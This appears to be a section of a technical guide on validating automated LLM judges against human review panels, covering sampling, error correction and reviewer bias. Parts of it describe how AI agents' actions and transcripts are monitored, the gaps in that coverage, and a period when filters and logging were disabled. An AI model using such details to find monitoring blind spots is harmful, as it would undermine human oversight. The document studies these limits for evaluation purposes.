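Twelve answers is hardly better than the eight in a random sample, so the best sample for estimating the overall rate is a poor one for finding out whether the judge fails dialect speakers. To find that out, a company has to sample many more dialect answers than their share of all answers would give, and then weight the results when it estimates the overall rate.

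Selecting cases by risk requires someone to decide what counts as risky. The AI judge's own uncertainty can be a guide, but some judges report very little. In MedQADE, the two AI judges that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained, so a rule that sent abstentions to a doctor would have sent none of their cases.

A panel can find errors much more efficiently by reading answers on which two judges disagree. Our judge is wrong on about 8,000 of its 100,000 ratings. Suppose a second judge differs from it on 6,000 answers, and the first judge is wrong on half of those. A panel that reads 400 of the disputed answers will find about 200 errors, compared with about 32 in a random sample of 400. But both judges make the other 5,000 errors, so a panel that reads only disputed answers will miss them all. The three AI systems that marked British psychology essays shared an error of this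 kind.

About a fifth of the Texas rescoring requests succeeded, but appeals are a skewed sample, so this is not the error rate for all exams. In the running example, a user who receives a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and almost certainly doesn't know that a judge passed it.

But an appeal can reveal a problem the company didn't anticipate. The teacher in Lowell noticed essays that didn't fit their scores without using anyone's list of risks. A few similar appeals can point to a group that the company then samples properly to find out how often the error occurs.

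### Searching near errors already found

The panel can also use the errors it has found to decide where to look next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) tested a version of this idea on chatbots that might give harmful answers. It used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test whose categories come from regulations and company policies.

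A chatbot's answer to the same prompt varies from one try to the next. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, the formula above gives a 10% chance of seeing one in five tries and a 95% chance in 150. Five clean answers are thus very weak evidence: they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, because the approximation is poor for such small samples.)

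Broadwater and Broadwater collected five answers to each prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer. They called a prompt a hidden failure if it produced no failures in the five-answer run but at least one in the 150-answer run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
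| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures among prompts clean at first | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the tenth ranked riskiest | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |

A sample can be large enough to measure the overall rate but much too small to find the individual prompts that can make a model fail. Collecting 30 times as many answers barely changed the overall rate measured in the short run, but the short run had found only about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and under a third of those that could make Gemma fail.

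The last row shows the effect of the ranking. A statistical model learned from the short run which features of a prompt's wording and meaning were associated with failures, then ranked the prompts that had looked clean. Broadwater and Broadwater scored each prompt with a version of the model that was trained on no other prompt with the same intent, so that it could not rely on recognising near-copies. Testing the top tenth found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

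Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest known failures, a much simpler method, did nearly as well as the trained model. It found hidden failures at 2.4 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 times for the trained model. Results on a smaller benchmark, StrongREJECT, pointed the same way, but some conditions had as few as two hidden failures, so these results add little evidence.

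In the dialect example, this partly avoids the need to define the group. If reviewers find two misrated answers that happen to be in the dialect, the company could send them the 50 most similar answers. If many of those are misrated too, someone may notice what they have in common. This depends on how the company measures similarity. If it compares only topics, two misrated dialect answers about heating grants will lead to 50 more answers about heating grants, nearly all in the standard language.

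The method also missed three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, which were outside the top tenth by risk score, so a prompt with a low score can still fail. Broadwater and Broadwater point out that the failure rate among the selected prompts is not an estimate for all prompts. For Qwen, the 40.8% rate among selected prompts is two and a half times the rate among all apparently clean prompts.

Errors by the automated judge are a more serious problem. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if the judge labelled even one of its 150 answers unsafe, so each prompt had 150 chances to produce a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 4,000, about 3.7% of safe prompts would count as hidden failures, close to the 3.8% reported for Gemma. For Qwen, one false alarm in about 860 answers would be enough to produce the reported rate. The success of the ranking shows that the failures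 were not all random errors, but it doesn't show that they were real, because a judge may consistently misread certain kinds of prompts.

One of the two researchers scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80% of them (kappa 0.60), and 17 of the judge's 90 failure labels were wrong. The 200 answers were not a random sample of the long runs, because a random draw of 100 answers from each model would have contained about eight failure labels, not 90. We therefore can't use this check to estimate how often the judge raises false alarms in those runs. Reading a few dozen of the answers that turned a clean prompt into a hidden failure would have been more useful.

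### Reviewing only flagged cases

Many organisations send people only the cases that an automated system has flagged, because most of the rest are fine and reading them seems wasteful. In the running example, the panel would review only answers the judge failed. Based on the counts in the first sample, 80% of those 5,000 answers are acceptable. A panel that reads 400 of them will find about 320 wrong verdicts and correctly conclude that the judge fails too many good answers.

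The panel will learn nothing about the 95,000 answers that the judge passed, of which about 4,000 are bad. It would see the same 400 cases whether none of those answers were bad or 40,000 were. It can't work out the judge's specificity either, because most of the bad answers are among the answers nobody reads. The company might respond to the 320 wrong verdicts by making the judge more lenient, which would let through more bad answers.

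Including a small random sample of the passed answers prevents this. If the company reserves 100 of the 400 places for them and reviewers recognise the bad ones, the panel can expect to find about four and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Four in 100 is a rough estimate, compatible with about 1,000 to 9,400 bad answers among the 95,000, but it is enough to show that there is a problem. The other 300 places can still go to flagged cases.

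A second automated system can also reveal misses, but only among the conversations it flags itself. In October 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* described a system in which Claude rates each conversation for safety just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. People who read only Claude's flags would miss the other 22% and an unknown number that neither system flagged.

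Business Today also gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If this means that the system flags 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 involves high-priority harm, then a million conversations would produce about 940 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe this situation in cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. The pressure to drop the random share is probably strongest when reviewers have more flagged cases than they can read.

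### Anthropic's monitoring volumes

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures alongside its R&D Automation Index on how it monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering work inside the company. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 21,000 in total.

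Another system examines the agents' transcripts afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one to two transcripts in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

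| Stage | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| All transcripts (implied) | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged for further automated review | about 100,000 |
| Escalated to people | about 50 |

People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million transcripts overall. This is a sensible use of their limited time if the aim is to deal with the worst cases. But reading those 50 cases can't establish whether the automated review was right to hold back the other 99,950, or how many bad transcripts the first system never flagged.

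Adding 50 random unflagged transcripts a week would help less here than in the running example. After a year, people would have read 2,600 of them. If all were clean, the rule of three would rule out a rate above about one in 870, but there could still be as many as 58,000 to 115,000 bad transcripts every week. The random sample would reveal a common blind spot in the monitoring but would almost certainly miss a problem that affects one transcript in a million.

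Checking fifty random transcripts from the flagged group would show more. If a year of these checks found no serious cases that the automated review had wrongly held back, the upper limit on the rate of such cases would be about 115 per 100,000.

Readers therefore need other evidence alongside the published volumes. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean developers, says outside verification would need published detection rates for known misbehaviour and attempts by an independent third party to get past the monitors. Campbell describes Anthropic's proposed oversight measures as covering how much agent activity the monitors see, how long review takes and how often the monitors flag something. A monitor could do well on all three and still miss most of the misbehaviour.

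Some cases may be missing from the pool that a panel samples. The Russian technology site iXBT reported such a gap in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), based on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological-weapons help and the logging on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there, and none of this traffic reached a monitoring system. No random sample of the monitored traffic, however large, could have included these conversations.

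Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over all the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. If those 62 were a random sample of the flagged transcripts, then by the rule of three, almost 5% of the flagged transcripts, or about 58, could still involve malicious use. If they were the most suspicious ones, the result is more reassuring. Either way, the result covers only the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. Anthropic said the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely.

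### Clustered cases

The formulas so far assume that each case is a separate draw. That assumption fails when cases come in clusters, such as several answers from one conversation or several essays from one class. If the judge misinterprets a user's first question, it may get every rating in that conversation wrong, so the panel learns little more from reading ten of them than from reading one.

For clusters of *m* cases each, a standard approximation gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

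$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other cases and 1 if they are identical for this purpose. Suppose the company saves time by choosing 40 conversations at random and sending the panel ten answers from each. If ρ is 0.3, the 400 answers give about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the limit after a clean sample rises from 0.75% to about 2.8%.

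A clustered sample can miss the dialect completely. If each user sticks to one language, 40 random conversations have a 45% chance of including no dialect. With 400 conversations, the chance is about one in 3,000. If the company can afford 400 readings, it should therefore take one answer from each of 400 conversations, unless reviewers need so long to understand each conversation that this becomes too expensive.

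In practice, a check can be both small and clustered. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an automated judge to estimate how long tasks would have taken people without AI. METR reports that the judge had been validated on only 34 human labels and that the transcripts came from seven technical staff in a single month. It lists both as limitations and says the judge may not generalise. If the labels were spread evenly over those seven people and ρ were again 0.3, they would be worth about 16 independent labels.

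### When a sample goes stale

A sample measures one version of the judge on one mix of cases, so the result may no longer hold if either changes. Suppose the chatbot launches in the region where people speak the dialect, and dialect answers rise from 2% to 10% of the total. The same judge still gets 20% of them wrong, but these errors now affect 2% of all ratings instead of 0.4%. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise say that predictions of where failures occur would need retesting as traffic or system configurations change.

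An update to the judge is easier to check, because the panel's verdicts on the old 400 answers remain valid as long as the rubric stays the same. The company can run the new version on those answers and recalculate sensitivity and specificity without taking the reviewers' time. It can also run both versions on all 100,000 answers and send the panel a sample of those whose ratings changed, which include every new error the update made on the 100,000. It still needs new cases to test the judge on anything the old ones don't contain.

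The company has to know about the update first. If the provider doesn't announce it, the company can rerun a fixed set of answers every week and investigate when more verdicts change than the judge's normal variation would explain. It should also record the exact model revision it uses. Broadwater and Broadwater used models hosted by another company and did not keep this record, so nobody can now be certain which version their failure counts describe.

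A continuous small sample is safer than one large sample a year, but its count of checked answers also restarts after each update to the judge. If the panel reads 100 fresh answers a week and finds no errors in the first week after an update, it can rule out only error rates above about 3% for the new version. Getting back to 0.75% takes four weeks without errors, and by then the provider may have updated the judge again.

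## Correcting automated scores with human labels

A panel that has labelled a few hundred fresh cases can use them to correct the automated score for all the rest. Suppose the provider updates the judge in the running example, and the new version passes 95% of the next 100,000 answers. The panel reads a random 400 of them blind, with these results:

| | Panel: acceptable | Panel: unacceptable | Total |
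|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: passed | 361 | 19 | 380 |
| Judge: failed | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The new judge passes 361 of 368 good answers (a sensitivity of 0.98) and catches 13 of 32 bad ones (a specificity of just over 0.40), while the old version caught only one bad answer in five. But the new judge still passes most bad answers, so its 95% pass rate is too high.

### Correcting a pass rate

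The formula for the pass rate one should expect from a judge also works in reverse, giving the true rate from the observed one:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.95 + 0.40 - 1}{0.98 + 0.40 - 1} = \frac{0.35}{0.38} \approx 0.92$$

About 8,000 of the 100,000 answers are therefore unacceptable, although the judge failed only 5,000. Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. They also show when a judge overstates a system's true rate of acceptable answers. This judge does so whenever the true rate is below 0.60/0.62, or about 97%, and understates it above that.

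The judge's pass rate moves only 0.38 points for each point of change in the true rate, so dividing by 0.38 turns a one-point change in the judge's pass rate into a real change of about 2.6 points. If the judge passes 93% next month, the corrected rate is about 87%. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 passes good and bad answers equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

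### How uncertain the correction is

The specificity of 0.40 comes from only 32 unacceptable answers, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.57. The formula puts the true rate of acceptable answers at 86% if specificity is 0.23 and at 94.5% if it is 0.57. The company could therefore have anywhere from 5,500 to 14,000 unacceptable answers.

The sensitivity is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of error in one variance, where *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* answers, θ is the corrected rate, and the panel labelled *m*<sub>1</sub> acceptable and *m*<sub>0</sub> unacceptable answers:

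$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

With 100,000 automated ratings, the first term is close to zero, so running the judge on a million more answers would barely improve the estimate. The other two terms are about equal here and together give a 95% interval of about 3% to 13% for the share of unacceptable answers.

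The panel's own count is a better estimate. The panel found 32 bad answers in a random sample of 400, which is 8%, with a confidence interval of 5.3% to 10.7%. For this batch, the company should report that figure instead of the corrected one.

The correction is useful when the panel has no labels for a batch, as with next month's 93% score. Lee and colleagues show that it can remain unbiased when the new answers differ from the labelled ones, unlike some rival methods. This works if the share of bad answers changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the chatbot starts making a new kind of mistake that the judge doesn't detect, the specificity falls and the old correction no longer applies.

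More labels narrow the interval, but how much depends on whether they are for good or bad answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a pass rate of 30%, narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 200 labels split evenly between good and bad answers. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each, then adding more of whichever type reduces the uncertainty most. In the running example, bad answers are hard to collect because the panel has to read 12 or 13 random answers to find one. The panel can't use answers the judge failed to make up the shortfall, because the judge's measured specificity on those would be 100% whatever its true specificity.

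Uncertainty about the judge's error rates can also change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system's failure rate is below a promised limit. Suppose the company promises that fewer than 10% of answers are unacceptable. If exactly 10% were unacceptable, the judge would fail 0.40 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 5.8% of all answers. It actually failed 5%. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could certify the chatbot when the judge failed less than about 5.7% of answers, with a 5% risk of certifying it wrongly. Because the company estimated those rates from 400 labels, the cut-off falls to about 4.0%, and the chatbot doesn't qualify.

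In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 automated ones, every practical method Feng and colleagues tried did worse than a test with perfectly known error rates. They call this loss of performance the "oracle gap".

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips sensitivity and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over all *N* cases and adds the average difference between human and judge on the *n* cases that the panel labelled:

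$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j\right)$$

In the running example, the judge's average is 0.95. The panel accepted 7 answers that the judge failed and rejected 19 that the judge passed. The average difference is therefore (7 − 19)/400 = −0.03, and the corrected average is 0.92. The method also works for graded scores. If a program gives a year group's essays an average of 4.6 and human markers score a random sample 0.3 lower on average than the program, the corrected average is 4.3.

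The judge's ratings show whether the panel happened to draw an unusually good or bad sample. If the judge passed 97% of the 400 sampled items but only 95% of the whole pool, the sample was probably a little better than the pool, and the formula adjusts for that.

The variance has one part for each average:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\text{judge})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{human} - \text{judge})}{n}$$

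The first part is again tiny. The second is small when the human and judge scores differ by nearly the same amount on every case. A judge that scores every case exactly one point too high is therefore as useful as a perfect one, because the correction removes a constant error.

A refinement multiplies the judge's ratings by a weight, so that a poor judge has less influence. With the best weight and a very large number of automated ratings, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and automated ratings. Each human label is then worth

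$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33, one of 0.7 makes it worth nearly 2, and one of 0.9 makes it worth more than 5.

The correlation in the running example is 0.48, and the best weight is 0.6:

| Method | Unacceptable share, 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's 400 labels alone | 5.3% to 10.7% | 400 |
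| Pass-rate correction | 3.2% to 12.8% | about 120 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 5.5% to 10.5% | about 460 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 5.7% to 10.3% | about 520 |

The 100,000 automated ratings add no more information than 120 more human labels would, even though the automated judge and the human panel agree on 93.5% of answers.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example is in between, at 0.23. Arawjo's software will not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

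### Kim's two-stage design

An organisation planning a check needs to know how many human labels to collect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a question of study design. In the first stage, the LLM judge rates every case. In the second, people rate a random subsample, and the organisers set each case's chance of selection. Kim keeps the human ratings in the final estimate, whereas researchers often use them only to show that a judge is good enough and then discard them.

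The organisers know each item's chance of being selected for human rating because they set it. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the automated judge predicts human ratings badly, although bad predictions make the estimate less precise.

Let *n*\* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number it needs with one:

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

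If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge (*n*\* = 200), and the squared correlation between automated and human ratings (ρ²) is 0.70, then adding 2,000 automated ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision to 65. With only 400 automated ratings, the study needs 93 human ones. It always needs at least 60 (200 × 0.30), however many cases the judge rates. The benefit of adding automated ratings also depends on ρ². When *n*\* is 100, increasing the automated ratings from 200 to 400 cuts the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

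Automated judges are often better at rating some things than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 criteria. The design therefore collects more human ratings in groups where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In Kim's example, two groups have 500 cases each, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The cheapest plan uses 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total.

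Kim compares this allocation with a plan that needs 195 ratings for the same precision, but that plan assigns 150 of them to the group where the judge is already good. Giving every case the same chance of selection would take about 101 ratings, only seven more than this allocation. In Kim's other comparisons with equal selection, the savings are up to 12.9% when the groups differ greatly and barely more than 2% when they differ moderately.

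The weak point in practice is ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. If a small pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the organisers will buy too few labels. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low ρ².

### The factor-of-two limit

An excellent automated judge would greatly reduce the number of human labels needed, but organisations often need to evaluate systems that are as good as any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it rates, correcting its ratings can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

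For pass/fail ratings, an example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are acceptable and the judge rates 80 of the 100 correctly. It could reach that accuracy by passing every answer, in which case its verdicts carry no information. They carry the most information when the judge fails all 20 bad answers and its 20 mistakes are all good answers that it also failed. The 60 answers it passed are then all acceptable, and half of the 40 it failed are too.

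Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Knowing the judge's verdict removes all the variance for the 60 answers and leaves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each of the other 40. The average is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so each label is worth 0.16/0.10 = 1.6 labels without a judge. For a system that is right a fraction θ of the time, with θ at least one half, the same calculation gives 2θ, which can't exceed 2.

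This calculation assumes that the judge gives only a pass or a fail, that the panel labels a random sample, and that the aim is to estimate one system's pass rate. Changing any of these can change the limit. In the example of the 100 answers, a panel that knew the 60 passes were correct could use all its labels on the 40 fails and save much more than half.

The limit also doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the system. This may be true of a large model rating a small one, or of a judge that is given the correct answer, since comparing an answer with the correct one is usually easier than finding the correct one. Even then, the judge may only slightly reduce the number of human labels needed. In the running example, the judge is right on 93.5% of answers and the chatbot on 92%, yet each human label is worth only 1.3 labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues also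 found smaller reductions in their experiments than the theoretical limit allows.

### Balanced samples need reweighting

Some audits include equal numbers of passes and fails so that reviewers see enough of both. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of how well AI agents carry out long data analyses. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each agent's answer with a reference answer. Three annotators then assessed 450 of the agents' answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample was balanced across five agents, six subject areas and the judge's two verdicts.

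| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge: incorrect | 9 | 212 | 221 |

The humans and the judge disagreed on 31 of the 450 cases, for 93.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.86. The judge erred more often towards leniency, wrongly passing 22 cases and wrongly failing 9. The paper describes 225 cases of each verdict, but its counts add up to 229 and 221.

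These counts give a reliable error rate for each type of verdict, 9.6% for passes and 4.1% for fails. Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity also depend on the mix of passes and fails in the sample, which the auditors chose. Estimating them for the whole benchmark requires weighting each row by its share of the benchmark's verdicts.

The agents' scores on LongDS-Bench ranged from 32% to 48%, close enough to an even split between correct and incorrect answers that reweighting changes them little. It lowers the score of the top agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48.5% to about 46%. This correction is rough because the audit was also balanced by subject. Sports accounts for 3 of the benchmark's 68 tasks but a sixth of the audited cases, so a full correction would need the errors for each subject.

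The same counts would mean something very different for a judge that passes 95% of answers:

| | Balanced sample as it stands | Reweighted to a 95% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 99.8% |
| Specificity | 91% | 34% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.47 |

After reweighting, the true pass rate is 0.95 × 207/229 + 0.05 × 9/221, or about 86%. A company that corrected the pass rate using the unweighted sensitivity and specificity would raise the automated score from 95%, already nine points too high, to 99%.

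### When the bias differs between systems

If an automated judge is equally lenient with every system, its scores are too high but its ranking can still be right. A bias that differs between systems can reverse the ranking. Suppose 90% of chatbot A's answers and 88% of chatbot B's are acceptable, and the judge passes 98% of the acceptable answers from each. B writes more confidently, so the judge catches only 20% of its unacceptable answers, compared with 40% of A's. The judge then passes 94.2% of A's answers and 95.8% of B's, ranking B higher even though A is better.

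Correcting both scores with one pair of error rates makes the mistake bigger. If the panel pools its labels, it finds a specificity of about 0.29, and the corrected rates are 86% for A and 92% for B. B's false lead grows from less than two points to six. To rank the chatbots correctly, the panel needs enough labels from each one to correct its score separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the same point about a single test set where a judge is more accurate on some kinds of output than others, and extends its method to correct each group separately.

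*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) includes a check for this kind of bias. In the study, 162 people worked with one of six GPT and Claude models on tasks such as writing a job application. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. For each task, three members of the researchers' lab scored a subsample without knowing which model had helped produce each piece.

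| Model family | GPT-5's average score | Human average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

The human raters and the judge both put the GPT family ahead, but the judge more than doubled its lead, from 0.12 to 0.29. If the human raters had preferred Claude by 0.10, a judge with the same differences from the human scores would still have put GPT first.

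GPT-5 was rating outputs from its own model family, and the judges in MedQADE tended to favour their own answers. The evidence that GPT-5 favoured its own family is weaker, because its extra generosity of 0.18 points towards GPT outputs was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Its scores also correlated less with the human scores on GPT outputs (0.18) than on Claude outputs (0.48), but the reported significance levels imply about 27 outputs per family, too few to rule out chance as the reason for that difference.

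High agreement doesn't protect a comparison from this problem. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, many agreement measures were near their highest when the risk of a false finding peaked. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, researchers combine several judges, set aside data for validation and have two people rate a random subset. They reach "substantial agreement" and still get a convincing but false result. Arawjo advises never running significance tests on uncorrected automated scores.

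### When a judge's bias can be identified

LLM judges often compare answers in pairs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can't determine from these comparisons alone how much a judge favours, say, longer answers. Developers try to do this because correcting a bias without human labels would be cheaper.

The standard model gives each answer *i* a quality θ<sub>*i*</sub>, and the judge's preference depends on the difference in quality. To allow for bias, developers add a term *c* × *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one as often as an advantage of two points would predict. It could be two points better, with no bias. The two could be equally good, with a bias of two points. Or the elaborate answer could be one point worse, with a bias of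 three. Every version predicts the same results, because for any number δ the changes

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

cancel out. More comparisons measure the two-point total more precisely but never show how to divide it.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed on 48 sets of real judgments that the model fitted the data equally well whatever size of bias they assumed. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A "debiased" ranking therefore depends on an assumption built into the software, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

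The correction works when an answer's level of detail is unrelated to its quality. In a test with 30 factual answers, five of them fully correct, the researchers added elaboration without regard to quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised recovery of the five best answers from 50% to 82%. On two other benchmarks, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse. If good answers tend to be more detailed, the correction takes away credit they deserve.

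One way to isolate the judge's bias is to show it terse and elaborate versions of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so any preference between them must come from the bias.

The other way is to have a panel provide trusted labels for at least ten items, so that a developer can check whether the correction brings the judge's scores closer to people's before applying it. In 6,000 trials, this check never approved a harmful correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues claim only that the true rate of such mistakes is at most 6%, probably because the trials reuse the same 48 sets of judgments. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% when no mistakes occur in 48 independent cases.

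### Treating the panel's label as the truth

All the methods that use human labels treat them as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Kim takes human ratings as the gold standard, while acknowledging that in clinical work this is a practical choice and not an established fact. These methods estimate the verdict the panel would have given if it had read everything.

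Suppose the 400 answers included 40 unacceptable ones and the panel missed eight. The true share is 10%, but the panel's count and both corrections still give 8%. If the panel reads 4,000 answers and keeps missing one unacceptable answer in five, its own interval narrows to between 7.2% and 8.8%, which excludes the true 10%.

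## How often reviewers catch errors

Reviewers in experiments have often missed far more than one unacceptable answer in five. They have also had trouble noticing that the errors they do find have a common cause.

### One error or a pattern

A careful reader with the right knowledge can spot a single wrong rating, but finding a pattern of errors requires a record of many cases, because no one reviewer sees enough of them.

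Suppose ten reviewers split the first sample of 400 answers, reading 40 each. The judge was wrong on 32 of the 400. Suppose also that 60 of the answers mention a deadline, and that the judge was wrong on 12 of those.

| | Average reviewer | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a deadline | 6 | 60 |
| Judge wrong on these | 1.2 | 12 (20%) |
| Other answers | 34 | 340 |
| Judge wrong on these | 2 | 20 (6%) |

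The average reviewer sees about one wrong verdict on a deadline and two on other things, and so has no reason to suspect that the judge does worse on deadlines. A reviewer has only about a 10% chance of seeing three or more deadline errors. In the pooled figures, the judge is wrong more than three times as often on deadlines as on other things. If deadlines made no difference, 12 or more errors in 60 answers would occur in only about one sample in 400.

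To build this table, the company needs the panel to record the topic, the language, the reviewer's reason and the reviewer's name for each disagreement. It needs the name because a single reviewer can also cause a cluster of disagreements. If one reviewer recorded 9 of the 12 deadline disagreements, the company should first check whether that reviewer is using an out-of-date list of deadlines.

Reviewers may not learn a system's weak spots through practice alone. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The researchers also mention successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

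### Wrong suggestions

Automation bias has been easiest to measure in medicine, where researchers can deliberately show doctors wrong suggestions. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category they believed a new AI product had suggested. The researchers had simulated the AI, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

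| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion from the AI system would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would score about 71% on the same mix of correct and incorrect suggestions, so their checking would add almost nothing. Inexperienced radiologists would make the results worse, scoring about 62%.

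*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because nobody was using a real product. Also, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. An automated judge that is wrong 8% of the time gives reviewers less reason to be suspicious, so they might accept its errors even more readily.

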